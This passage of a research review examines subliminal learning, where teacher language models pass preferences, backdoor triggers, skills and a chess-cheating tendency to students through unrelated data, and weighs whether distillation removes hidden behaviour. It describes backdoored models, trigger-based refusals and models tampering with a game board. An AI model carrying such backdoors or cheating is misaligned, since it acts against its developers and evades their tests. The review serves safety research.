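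It isn't clear how much reusing the teacher's seed would matter in a long distillation run on ordinary data. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, it made almost no difference to how often students agreed with their teachers, but a small unrelated trait could pass to a student without affecting that agreement much.

### From one step to many

After its first step, the student is no longer at the shared starting weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the next step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the digit experiment and computed two gradients at each step: the one the student was following and the one that would have improved its digit classification. Across 100 random seeds, the students averaged 55.28 percent accuracy, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 percent.

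The two gradients were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). But the similarity was positive on 78 percent of steps, and its small effects added up over a few hundred steps. To test whether this slight alignment was the cause, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed toward better digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.14 percent, but the students matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs as well as before.

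This intervention would be an excellent defense if it didn't require knowing which trait to remove. Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which penalizes the student for departing from its original outputs early in training and relaxes the penalty later. This method doesn't require knowing the trait, but it only reduced accuracy to 48.97 percent. It delayed most of the transfer rather than preventing it, since the student caught up as the penalty faded.

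Li and colleagues explain the slow accumulation by dividing the student's update into three parts. One keeps the squared form that makes the single-step result work. The other two come from the drift in the Jacobians during training and from the teacher's other training examples, and they argue that these average out like noise. This is plausible and fits the measurements, but they assume the averaging rather than prove it.

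The analysis also suggests why the choice of inputs matters. The theorem holds for any inputs, but the size of the effect depends on how strongly the outputs on those inputs are linked to the trait. In the digit experiment, random noise transferred more than real digit images did. In the cat experiment, students chose cats 90.8 percent of the time after training on numbers, 63.1 percent after training on gibberish and 34.3 percent after training on answers to medical questions. Medical answers leave more room for open hints than numbers do, so hidden transfer may account for only part of the 34.3 percent. Ordinary text may weaken the effect considerably without preventing it.

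### How a number can carry a preference

None of this identifies which numbers in the owl experiment matter, or why. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation called token entanglement. A language model has far more tokens than internal dimensions to represent them, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, perhaps "087". The teacher then writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" becomes more likely to say "owl". If so, transfer should stop when the entangled numbers are missing from the data. Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested data without those numbers, and the transfer continued.

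Schrodi's group instead proposed that the preference passes through divergence tokens. At most positions in a list, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same next token. At a few positions, several continuations are about equally likely, and the preference determines which one the teacher writes. Morgulis and Hewitt describe how these choices accumulate over many samples until the student can learn the preference from them. If this explanation is right, the rare divergent positions should carry nearly all of the signal. They made up about 5 to 8 percent of the training data. Excluding them from the loss suppressed transfer, while training on them alone preserved or strengthened it. Finetuning a single early layer was also enough to transfer the preference, whereas later layers contributed very little.

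These experiments are good evidence about where the signal is, but they don't explain why learning to write 571 instead of 572 at such a position should make a model like owls. The theorem partly explains this, since a student with the teacher's starting weights will tend to reproduce the choice by changing the same weights that the preference depends on.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the model's weights, as meaningless as the random connections in the digit classifier. They added random noise to the model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the links were meaningful, the noise should have obscured them and weakened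 the transfer. Instead, the noise made transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B.

If accidental links carry the trait, that would help explain why a different model doesn't pick it up and why, as Cloud and colleagues had found, shuffling the numbers in an answer destroys the signal. But Hadley and Gultepe tried only one kind of noise, on two fairly small models, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't prove that accidental links are the main cause in an unmodified model. The noise might have strengthened transfer for another reason. It could have made the teacher less certain about its next number, so that the preference changed more of its choices. That would fit the divergence-token account equally well. The two accounts are also compatible, because the divergence-token account concerns the positions where the signal appears and the accidental-link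 account concerns its origin in the weights.

### A single direction in the activations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) say they think the teacher's system prompt works mainly by adding a steering vector, and that finetuning on the numbers the teacher generated installs a similar vector in the student. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behavior in some direction. They computed the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the prompt.

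Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers stopped almost all of the preference from transferring, even though the system prompt was still there. Giving a teacher the vector without the system prompt did transfer the preference. After training, undoing the change along the student's own learned vector removed more than half of the trait.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. If adding the vector for an animal doesn't make a model favor that animal, then a student that learns the vector shouldn't favor it either. Across 16 animals, the strength of steering correlated with the strength of transfer at 0.75. Steering failed entirely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and preferences for them didn't transfer either. The account also explains why transfer depends on a shared model, because different models represent the same animal by different directions.

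Hadley and Gultepe found evidence against this for teachers with system prompts. They froze the student and trained only a single steering vector on the teacher's numbers. When the teacher had been steered with a vector, the trained vector transferred the preference better than ordinary finetuning did. When the teacher had a system prompt, the trained vector failed to transfer the preference. Similarly, ordinary finetuning produced something very like the teacher's vector in students of steered teachers, but not in students of prompted teachers.

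The second of these comparisons is less damaging than it looks, because Hadley and Gultepe built their reference vector from requests such as "Tell me about" an animal, while Blank and colleagues measured the change caused by the teacher's system prompt. A student could learn that change without resembling the reference vector. The failure of the trained vector is harder to dismiss, since training could have produced any direction. But the trained vector was restricted to one layer, and the models differed from Blank and colleagues' main one, Qwen2.5-7B. Blank and colleagues themselves say that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

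A single direction probably explains much of the preference in some models but may describe it poorly in others. This account doesn't extend in any obvious way to the digit classifiers, which have no system prompt for a vector to approximate. If it held generally, it would help developers predict which traits are likely to pass to a student. One direction might capture a simple preference more easily than a policy of behaving differently under rare conditions, though later experiments have also transferred skills and backdoors.

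### Low-rank training and the amount of data

Most of these experiments trained the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the original. Full finetuning trains all the weights directly, without this limit.

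Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that training with LoRA produces the effect. In their experiments, transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and weak again at high ranks, and it disappeared under full finetuning. They suggest that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by learning the preference entangled with them, although it could instead memorize how often each number occurs. They leave open why some runs learn the preference and others memorize the frequencies. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full finetuning in three models. If the effect occurred only with LoRA, it would matter little for distillation into an earlier checkpoint, which would normally train all the weights.

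Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully finetuned student. With 500,000 different sequences, the fully finetuned student and students at every rank all acquired the preference strongly.

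Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still favored cats less than students did after two passes through 25,800. Feng and colleagues argue that a student can memorize a small dataset, but with enough different examples it is simpler to learn the process that generated them, which includes the preference. Consistent with this, penalties that kept the student's weights close to the original made transfer stronger. Their figures are for the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of what typically happens.

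Other results suggest that the effect doesn't need LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer under full finetuning with only 10,000 sequences, using teachers biased with a steering vector instead of a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested students based on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, after training them on 100,000 number sequences. The average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's preferred answer fell only slightly, from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. Fully finetuned students of a cat-loving teacher still generated cats more often than the original model did.

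Studies also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimizer. Blank and colleagues reported that transfer in language models fails with plain gradient descent and needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately. Nief and colleagues achieved transfer with plain gradient descent, as did Morgulis and Hewitt. Feng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent transferred the preference with 100,000 different examples but not with 10,000 examples repeated for the same number of training steps. The amount of data therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement about both full finetuning and optimizers.

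This suggests that distilling a suspect model into its own earlier checkpoint may not be safe. Such a run would probably train every weight on millions of different examples, and the apparent protection of full finetuning disappeared under those conditions. However, the experiments tested only simple preferences that were always active in the teacher, so they don't measure how often a hidden behavior would pass to the student.

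Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that transfer depends on context, doesn't rely on the comparison between ranks. They trained a rank-8 Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers with that prompt, 0.9 percent with Qwen's default prompt, and 13 percent with no system prompt. In other students, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect.

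The wolf student had therefore acquired a conditional behavior that nobody planted, triggered by the system prompt. Its teacher's preference had been active in every answer, and the condition came from the student's own training. A developer who tested this student with the default prompt would have concluded that the preference hadn't transferred. Tests of a distilled student should at least include the exact system prompt and conversation format used during distillation.

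## Whether skills and triggers also pass through unrelated data

The teacher's preferences for owls and cats were always active, and a short system prompt was enough to produce them. A backdoor should be harder to pass on because the student has to learn both a behavior and the condition that triggers it, and that condition is never met while the teacher writes lists of numbers.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether a backdoor, two skills, and a tendency to cheat at chess can pass to a student through unrelated data. In each experiment below, the teacher and student started from the same pretrained model.

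### A trigger that passed through numbers

Dubiński and colleagues finetuned a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The training data had 226 prompts with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no names and English answers. They trained three teachers this way, each with a different random seed. On average, the teachers answered in French on 95.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none of the other prompts.

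Each teacher then continued lists of numbers, which contained no names, questions or French. The students learned from soft labels that covered only the 29 tokens that can appear in a valid list, so the labels couldn't show a raised probability of a French word either.

After 16 passes through about 90,000 lists, the students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never on the other prompts. The rate was 20.2 percent for female names missing from the teacher's training data, and 17.3 percent when the name appeared in an unfamiliar sentence. So the students had learned a general rule about female names rather than a list of particular names.

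The three students' rates varied a lot, at 15.0, 16.8 and 38.8 percent. The student with the highest rate had the teacher with the strongest backdoor, measured by how much a female name raised the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one. But three runs are too few to establish a relationship.

The usual precaution in clean distillation is to remove examples that contain the trigger or the hidden behavior. Here the data contained neither, and part of the backdoor still passed to the student. So filtering out both is not enough when teacher and student share their starting weights. We would expect this from the theorem about shared weights, provided that learning the French rule slightly changed the teacher's number predictions.

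The original model already knew what female names and French are, which may have helped because the student only had to connect them. A random string as the trigger would be a harder test, and Dubiński and colleagues didn't try one. But a model that behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching would also be connecting things it already knows.

An earlier informal experiment, *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, had a different result. Sudarsh Kunnavakkam and a collaborator finetuned a Llama teacher to talk about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Students trained on its answers to ordinary prompts mentioned owls more often than control students did, but "mango" had no special effect. The teacher had sometimes talked about owls without the trigger, and although the researchers filtered out those answers, the students may still have picked up a constant, weak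 tendency to mention them. In testing, Dubiński and colleagues' teachers stayed in English without the trigger, perhaps because the examples with male names taught them when to do so.

### Skills and a tendency to cheat

A student might seem to gain a skill when training has only drawn out something it could already do. To rule this out, Dubiński and colleagues needed a skill that no pretrained model could have. They built a tiny neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and asked a language model to predict its outputs. The teacher, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, needed 50,000 examples to learn this. They measured success by

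$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the predictions}}{\text{variance of the true outputs}}$$

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The teacher wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and answered 10,000 everyday instructions. The researchers removed digits and words related to the task from both the text and the soft labels. They repeated the whole experiment with three random networks and obtained these values of $R^2$.

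| Random network | Best linear fit | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The main result, 0.38, is the best of the three and the only one above the linear fit, so the evidence that students learned much of the network's nonlinear behavior is fairly weak. But even 0.21 is remarkable for a student trained only on words. Before distillation, the original model answered in the right format on just 3 of 3,000 inputs.

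The other skill was counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which the original model could do, but unreliably. Training the original model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 percent. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 percent. In a second version, the researchers trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, in both teacher and student. That student reached 59.8 percent, while its teacher reached 95.2 percent.

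Mansurov and colleagues tested whether exam knowledge transfers, with less convincing results. They finetuned teachers on the questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and trained students on the teachers' number sequences. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on average. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 when the teacher had never trained on the test, a difference of three questions out of 198. On ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, the same student rose from 50.0 to 56.3 percent, while its control fell to 47.4. That gap is harder to dismiss, but the teacher had practiced answering with a single letter, so some of the gain may come from how the student handles that format.

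Dubiński and colleagues tested models in a chess environment where the only way to beat the engine is to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the board. They searched for a steering vector that made a Qwen model cheat, and the steered model won 90.6 percent of its games. Students trained on number lists generated by the steered model tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of episodes and won 43.2 percent. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9 percent of episodes, and students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3 percent. The steered model's three students had individual cheating rates of 62.5, 62.5 and 50.0 percent. The effect is clear, but these estimates are rough because each student played only 64 episodes.

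The chess result is closer to the owl experiments than to the backdoor, because the steering vector was active while the teacher wrote numbers and the original model already cheated occasionally. Still, the result shows that the transmitted trait can be a way of acting over many steps, as well as a one-word preference.

### Whether one direction could carry a rule or a skill

Steering vectors seem to explain much of the transfer of simple preferences, at least in some models. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that a constant vector can also carry a conditional rule. Researchers added the same vector at the last position of every prompt, and the model's behavior changed only when the trigger was present. The vector can work by making the model attend to the trigger earlier in the text. Dubiński and colleagues used a teacher with this kind of vector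 in one of their backdoor experiments.

The vectors did worse on skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on the random-network task, and it scored 0.39 on ordinary test inputs, about the same as the student. When they added one half to every input, the vector fell to 0.11 and the student only to 0.29. In letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8 percent accuracy. It got nothing right on true counts between 11 and 15, which were beyond its training range, while the better student got 11.1 percent right.

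None of the system prompts tested came close to the better students either. The best counting prompt reached 29.8 percent, and even with 128 worked examples, the original model did slightly worse on the random-network task than guessing the average. So the students had learned something that a prompt couldn't supply and a single-layer vector only partly captured. Vectors at several layers together might capture more.

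### Soft labels and sampled text

On the random-network task, a student trained on the teacher's sampled text always answered in the right format but scored 0.00, so it evidently learned the format without the function. Letter counting did pass through sampled text, and needed only 11,000 answers. Soft labels may therefore matter less when the student already has some of the ability.

The French backdoor did pass through sampled numbers, but much less efficiently than through soft labels. Dubiński and colleagues trained one student on 4.5 million lists, compared with 90,000 in the soft-label experiments. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million lists. The share of prompts with female names that it answered in French reached 17.0 percent, then dropped to 8.5 percent by the end of training. It never answered the other prompts in French.

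This comparison probably overstates the advantage of soft labels. In the sampled-text experiment, the teacher's backdoor came from a steering vector instead of finetuning, and the student trained with rank-1 LoRA instead of rank 8. The soft-label students also trained on each list 16 times, or about 1.4 million lists counting repeats, so the sampled-text student had 50 times as many different lists but only about three times as much training.

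Mansurov and colleagues make a more direct comparison, because they trained students on the same 3,000 number sequences with each kind of label. The table shows how often their larger Gemma student refused a request containing the trigger.

| Trigger | Original model | Sampled numbers | Soft labels on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| "BadMagic" | 4.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
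| "86465" | 5.5% | 5.5% | 35.0% |
| "19152" | 5.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% |

Training on sampled numbers transferred nothing. With soft labels, the triggers made of digits transferred best, and the one made of common words didn't transfer. That trigger had been the most effective of the four when the same model learned from everyday instructions. These results fit De Muri and colleagues' explanation that a backdoor transfers when pieces of its trigger are common in the data, since lists of numbers are full of digits. The pattern is less clear in the Qwen students.

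The data in this experiment was therefore more related to the backdoor than it looks. The soft labels also covered the teacher's 1,000 most probable tokens, which could include the first words of a refusal. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment excluded both routes, so it is better evidence that a backdoor can pass through unrelated data.

Some of Mansurov and colleagues' students seem to have learned a broader rule than the teacher's. In one set of Qwen students, apparently those trained on numbers, 14 of 60 refusals described the trigger as an error in the request. One student declined to write a database query, saying that "BadMagic" isn't valid syntax. A developer could easily mistake such an answer for sensible caution.

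Simple preferences can pass through sampled text, but the best way to sample varies. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, while a preference for eagles transferred best when it sampled more randomly. They suspect the best method depends on how concentrated the teacher's probabilities are at the few positions where the preference changes which token it picks. If the teacher splits its probability among several digits, always writing the most probable one hides the split.

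### Why ordinary backdoors usually vanish

In contrast to these findings, De Muri and colleagues' six ordinary backdoors mostly disappeared in clean distillation. Neither a shared base model nor soft labels fully explains the difference, because their student also learned from soft labels, came from the same Llama 2 family as its teachers, and probably had the same starting weights as most of them.

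Data selection may partly explain the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues first discarded any list that the original model would have written identically. For each remaining list, they calculated how much more probable it was under the teacher than under the original model, and kept the half with the largest difference. This concentrates whatever signal the numbers carry. A developer would have no reason to do this and could instead discard the most characteristic outputs, though that might also remove useful things the teacher had learned. Dubiński and colleagues don't report the main experiment without this selection, so its contribution is unknown, but they describe no such selection for the 4.5 million sampled lists, which suggests that transfer doesn't require it.

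Transfer of the French backdoor depended heavily on which weights were trained. It transferred well when rank-8 LoRA changed only the attention layers of teacher and student. When rank-8 LoRA changed all layers, the students' French rate never exceeded 1.0 percent, and raising the student's rank to 32 didn't help. Rank 1 on all layers gave 3.5 percent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that transfer weakens as the number of trainable weights grows, and they acknowledge that training only the attention layers is unrealistic. But the chess students trained with rank 32 on all layers, so this isn't a general rule. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments with common trigger words, transfer of the French backdoor rose with rank, from 61.6 percent at rank 8 to 74.8 percent at rank 64. Students that see pieces of the trigger may learn the backdoor differently from students that see only numbers.

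Some students also received far more training than others. Mansurov and colleagues' students processed 9,000 examples (three passes through 3,000), while the French students processed about 160 times as many. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, full finetuning blocked the transfer of simple preferences only on small datasets. If backdoors behave the same way, some of the reassuring results may not hold on larger ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by fully finetuning a student on millions of unselected outputs from a backdoored teacher.

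## Transfer between networks with different starting weights

The theorem about shared weights gives no reason to expect a trait to pass through unrelated data to a student with different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5. Later experiments suggest that when the student learns from sampled numbers, different starting weights reduce transfer, often a great deal, without eliminating it. Different weights help much less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, or when the data has a meaning that any capable model could pick up.

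### Null results between model families

Blank and colleagues trained students on number lists written by a teacher model from a different family. The two models were Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used a system prompt to give the teacher a favorite animal. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the student named that animal, with the original model's rate in brackets.

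| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 1.2 (2.0) | 5.2 (10.1) | 2.6 (8.4) |
| Qwen to OLMo | 1.7 (1.5) | 13.2 (11.9) | 6.2 (11.3) |

When teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B, the student named cats 67.7 percent of the time. Sharing a model family was not enough for transfer. Numbers from the 7B teacher with the cat preference changed the cat rate of Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

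These results rule out a large effect but not a small one, because Blank and colleagues compared the students with the original models instead of with control students trained on neutral numbers. Three of the six rates in the table fell by roughly half or more. Finetuning on another model's numbers may itself lower these rates, which could hide a weak transferred preference.

Blank and colleagues also tested their explanation that the signal depends on how a particular model represents the animal. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured how well it predicted text from a model with that trait. Steering improved Qwen's and OLMo's predictions of their own numbers, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's. When they steered two versions of OLMo-3-7B that share a base model, each version got better at predicting the other's numbers, though it improved less than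 it did on its own.

### Changing one shared property at a time

Qwen and OLMo differ in starting weights, training data, architecture and much else. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these differences in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by using families of small models whose developers had varied one factor at a time. Most of their experiments used versions of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Some versions had the same starting weights but were trained on the pretraining data in a different order, and others differed in both. They also used a family of OLMo models with a billion parameters to vary the pretraining text.

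Three Pythia models described as having new starting weights and the original model's data order did not keep those new weights. Tang and colleagues compared the saved checkpoints and found that the weights differed from the original's at step 0 but matched them exactly at step 1, so something had evidently reset them. The researchers had to pretrain new models to get a proper comparison. A developer who needs a student with new weights would do well to check the weights directly, since a label or a random seed may not match what the training code did.

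The models in these experiments complete text and don't follow instructions, so the researchers taught each teacher to finish sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a student trained on 10,000 of its continuations. Each student had a control trained in the same way on numbers from the teacher's base model. The gain is the student's probability for the animal minus the control's, measured on new sentences of the same kind.

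Tang and colleagues repeated this thousands of times with different training settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. To estimate how many such runs chance would produce, they used a permutation test, shuffling the student and control labels 20,000 times and recounting after each shuffle. The smallest p-value this test could give was about 0.00005, and every condition reached it. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, the student beat every control in 5,010 runs, while 95 percent of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer.

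| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same start, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
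| OLMo, different start, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer happened under some settings in every condition, so the networks don't strictly need to share starting weights. The test doesn't show that transfer is common or strong. The medians cover only the runs that beat every control, so the typical gain across all runs was probably smaller. Gains of one to three points are small enough that Blank and colleagues' comparison could have missed them.

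The largest gains between different Pythia models are also probably larger than a developer would see in practice. Many of them came after long training on numbers, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, and a developer would probably stop before a student became that bad. The damage doesn't explain the transfer, because controls trained on neutral numbers were damaged similarly but didn't acquire the preference. The training barely harmed the OLMo models, so their figures are a better guide to a practical run. Their median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 when starting weights and corpus both differed, a much smaller gap than Pythia's.

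The table also suggests that the random weights at the start of pretraining matter less than the finished pretrained model. Among OLMo models trained on different text, sharing starting weights gave no advantage. Among Pythia models it did help, but far less than sharing the finished model. Tang and colleagues also pretrained Pythia-160M again with the original seeds, data order and training code version. Transfer between the rerun and the original was about as strong as between models trained on the data in different orders. Small numerical differences, such as those from different hardware, can accumulate over a long run. For language models, most of the extra risk seems to come from building the teacher and student on the same pretrained weights.

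The researchers also tested what carries the preference when teacher and student are the same model. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's continuations, then built lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. These lists had none of the teacher's ordering, but they preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. This partly conflicts with Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling numbers destroys the signal, perhaps because models differ in how much the signal depends on frequency and how much on order.

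Transfer depended heavily on which numbers were frequent. When Tang and colleagues assigned the same frequencies to different numbers, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. A student whose weights differ from the teacher's can learn the teacher's frequencies, but it may not link those numbers to the same animal.

### Teachers that score the student's own text

The dependence on a shared model mostly disappeared when Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation. The student continued ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied its full probabilities at each position. The teachers had acquired their preference for a particular animal from about 8,000 synthetic documents, which mentioned in passing, for example, that people love bears more than any other animal. The researchers excluded any prompt or continuation that mentioned an animal. Each control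 student learned from a "placebo" teacher finetuned on similar documents that never mentioned animals.

The preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These included Pythia models of different sizes, pairs of Pythia and OLMo models, and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Among the versions of Pythia-160M, every student showed a stronger preference than its control, and students built on the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. As a teacher, Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but as a student it acquired little from any of them.

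This is weaker evidence against relying on new weights than it looks, because the labels were more related to bears than the text was. The labels were the teacher's probabilities for all 50,304 tokens at each position, including "bear". After finetuning, the teacher put words related to its favorite animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. A student that matches those probabilities learns directly that "bear" is a likely word, even if the word never appears in the text.

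To measure how much the animal names mattered, Tang and colleagues removed 43 tokens for them from both models' outputs, then trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely remaining tokens at each position. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but stayed above the control level. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, so most of the transfer between those two models seems to have come from the animal names. The little that remained between copies might have come from a hidden signal or from related words.

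This explanation doesn't apply to the French backdoor in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, which passed through labels restricted to the tokens of a number list. But their teacher and student shared a base model. Nobody seems to have shown that soft labels can transfer a backdoor between unrelated models when every word related to the backdoor has been removed.

Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens doesn't remove the openly informative labels. In the bear experiments, the preference transferred most strongly when the loss used the teacher's top 5 to 30 tokens, and less strongly when it used the whole vocabulary. Truncation may still block memorized associations whose tokens rank far down in the teacher's predictions.

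The strength of a teacher's preference also did not predict how much of it the students acquired. The researchers rewrote the synthetic documents so that bears appeared either near the beginning or near the end. The two sets of teachers favored bears about equally, but students acquired much less of the preference from teachers trained on documents with bears near the beginning. Writing the statements in the first person gave the teachers a stronger preference but made them transmit less of it. These experiments used one animal and one small model, so the direction of each effect may not hold elsewhere.

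### Students early in pretraining

All of these students had been pretrained, so none started from random weights. The closest evidence about a randomly initialized student comes from experiments that used Pythia's early checkpoints as students and teachers.

With sampled numbers, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. The rise could have come from better teachers, more receptive students or both. Tang and colleagues therefore paired teachers from 13 checkpoints with students from the same 13. The transfer from checkpoint $i$ to checkpoint $j$ was roughly

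$$G_{ij} \approx s_i\, r_j$$

where $s_i$ measures how well checkpoint $i$ transmits a preference and $r_j$ how readily checkpoint $j$ acquires one. With a correction for how close the two checkpoints were, this product explained 95 to 98 percent of the variation. The two abilities developed at different times. For example, Pythia-160M at 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student.

With soft labels, the change came much earlier. The researchers used checkpoints from 1,000 steps to the end of pretraining at 143,000. A teacher built from the 2,000-step checkpoint passed its preference to students from later checkpoints in all 33 grids of teachers and students. Teachers from later checkpoints had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to a student from the 2,000-step checkpoint. The ability to acquire a preference appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps.

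By step 2,000, a Pythia model has been trained on about 4.2 billion tokens (each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). If it still can't pick up a teacher's preference, a randomly initialized student presumably can't either at the start of distillation. This is encouraging for the proposal to remove hidden conditional behavior by distilling into a freshly initialized network. The preference failed to transfer even though the labels included the word "bear".

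But a random student won't remain in this state, because learning language takes far more training than the brief finetuning in these experiments. In the standard recipe, the student generated 20,000 continuations of up to 128 tokens each, or at most about 2.6 million tokens. A Pythia model became receptive after training on at most about 8 billion tokens of ordinary text. If a random student develops at a similar rate, it will become receptive partway through distillation, while the teacher is still supplying the labels. Tang and colleagues didn't follow a student through that process.

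The early student may also have acquired so little because a model at 2,000 steps knows too little about animals to have a favorite, however it is trained. When the researchers finetuned early checkpoints directly on documents about bears, those models also acquired only weak preferences. This explanation is less reassuring because the student's resistance would come from a general lack of ability, which successful distillation has to remove.

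A randomly initialized student might even become more like its teacher than the other students did. It starts without the associations between words that a student pretrained on ordinary text already has, so it will learn nearly all of them from the teacher. This might make it more sensitive to small distortions in the teacher's probabilities, or the amount of ordinary material might outweigh those distortions. The checkpoint experiments can't show which is more likely.

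### Matching output layers in digit classifiers

The digit classifiers give some idea of why a shared start helps. In the original experiment, a student learned digits by matching the teacher's auxiliary outputs on random noise, but only if it had the teacher's starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues gave new random weights to one part of the student at a time.

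With enough auxiliary outputs, students learned to classify digits even when they shared only their output layers with the teacher. This worked for students with entirely new hidden layers, students with one layer more or fewer than the teacher, and even a convolutional network. Randomizing the auxiliary output layer greatly reduced accuracy, and randomizing the class output layer reduced it to chance.

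A little algebra helps to explain this. Let $z$ be the final hidden layer's activations, $A$ the weights that turn them into auxiliary outputs, and $C$ the weights that turn them into class outputs. Suppose teacher and student keep the same $A$, and ignore the bias terms. A student that matches the auxiliary outputs satisfies

$$A z_{\text{student}} = A z_{\text{teacher}}$$

This experiment has 256 activations, so if $A$ has 256 independent rows, the only solution is $z_{\text{student}} = z_{\text{teacher}}$, however different the earlier layers are. With fewer independent rows, the student's activations only have to match the teacher's in some directions. The student can classify real digits if its activations on them also match well enough and its $C$ is close to the teacher's trained $C$.

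If the student has a different matrix $A'$, it can match the outputs with activations that encode the same information differently. Its class layer then decodes them incorrectly. When the hidden layers start from the same weights, training can partly correct a mismatched $A'$, because the student trains $A'$ too. Training on noise can't correct $C$ because it doesn't use $C$. Brockers and colleagues' theory predicts that no usable signal remains when both the hidden layers and the auxiliary layer are new, as in a completely fresh student.

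This makes the digit experiment a poor guide to distilling a language model into random weights. A language model uses the same output layer for numbers and animal names, and training a randomly initialized student on ordinary text would train that whole layer. The student therefore wouldn't have untrained outputs mismatched with what the rest of the network learned. It could still connect numbers to animals differently from its teacher, in which case copying the teacher's numbers wouldn't transfer the preference. The experiment does show that neither new hidden layers nor a different architecture is enough to block transfer.

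### Transfer through meaningful text

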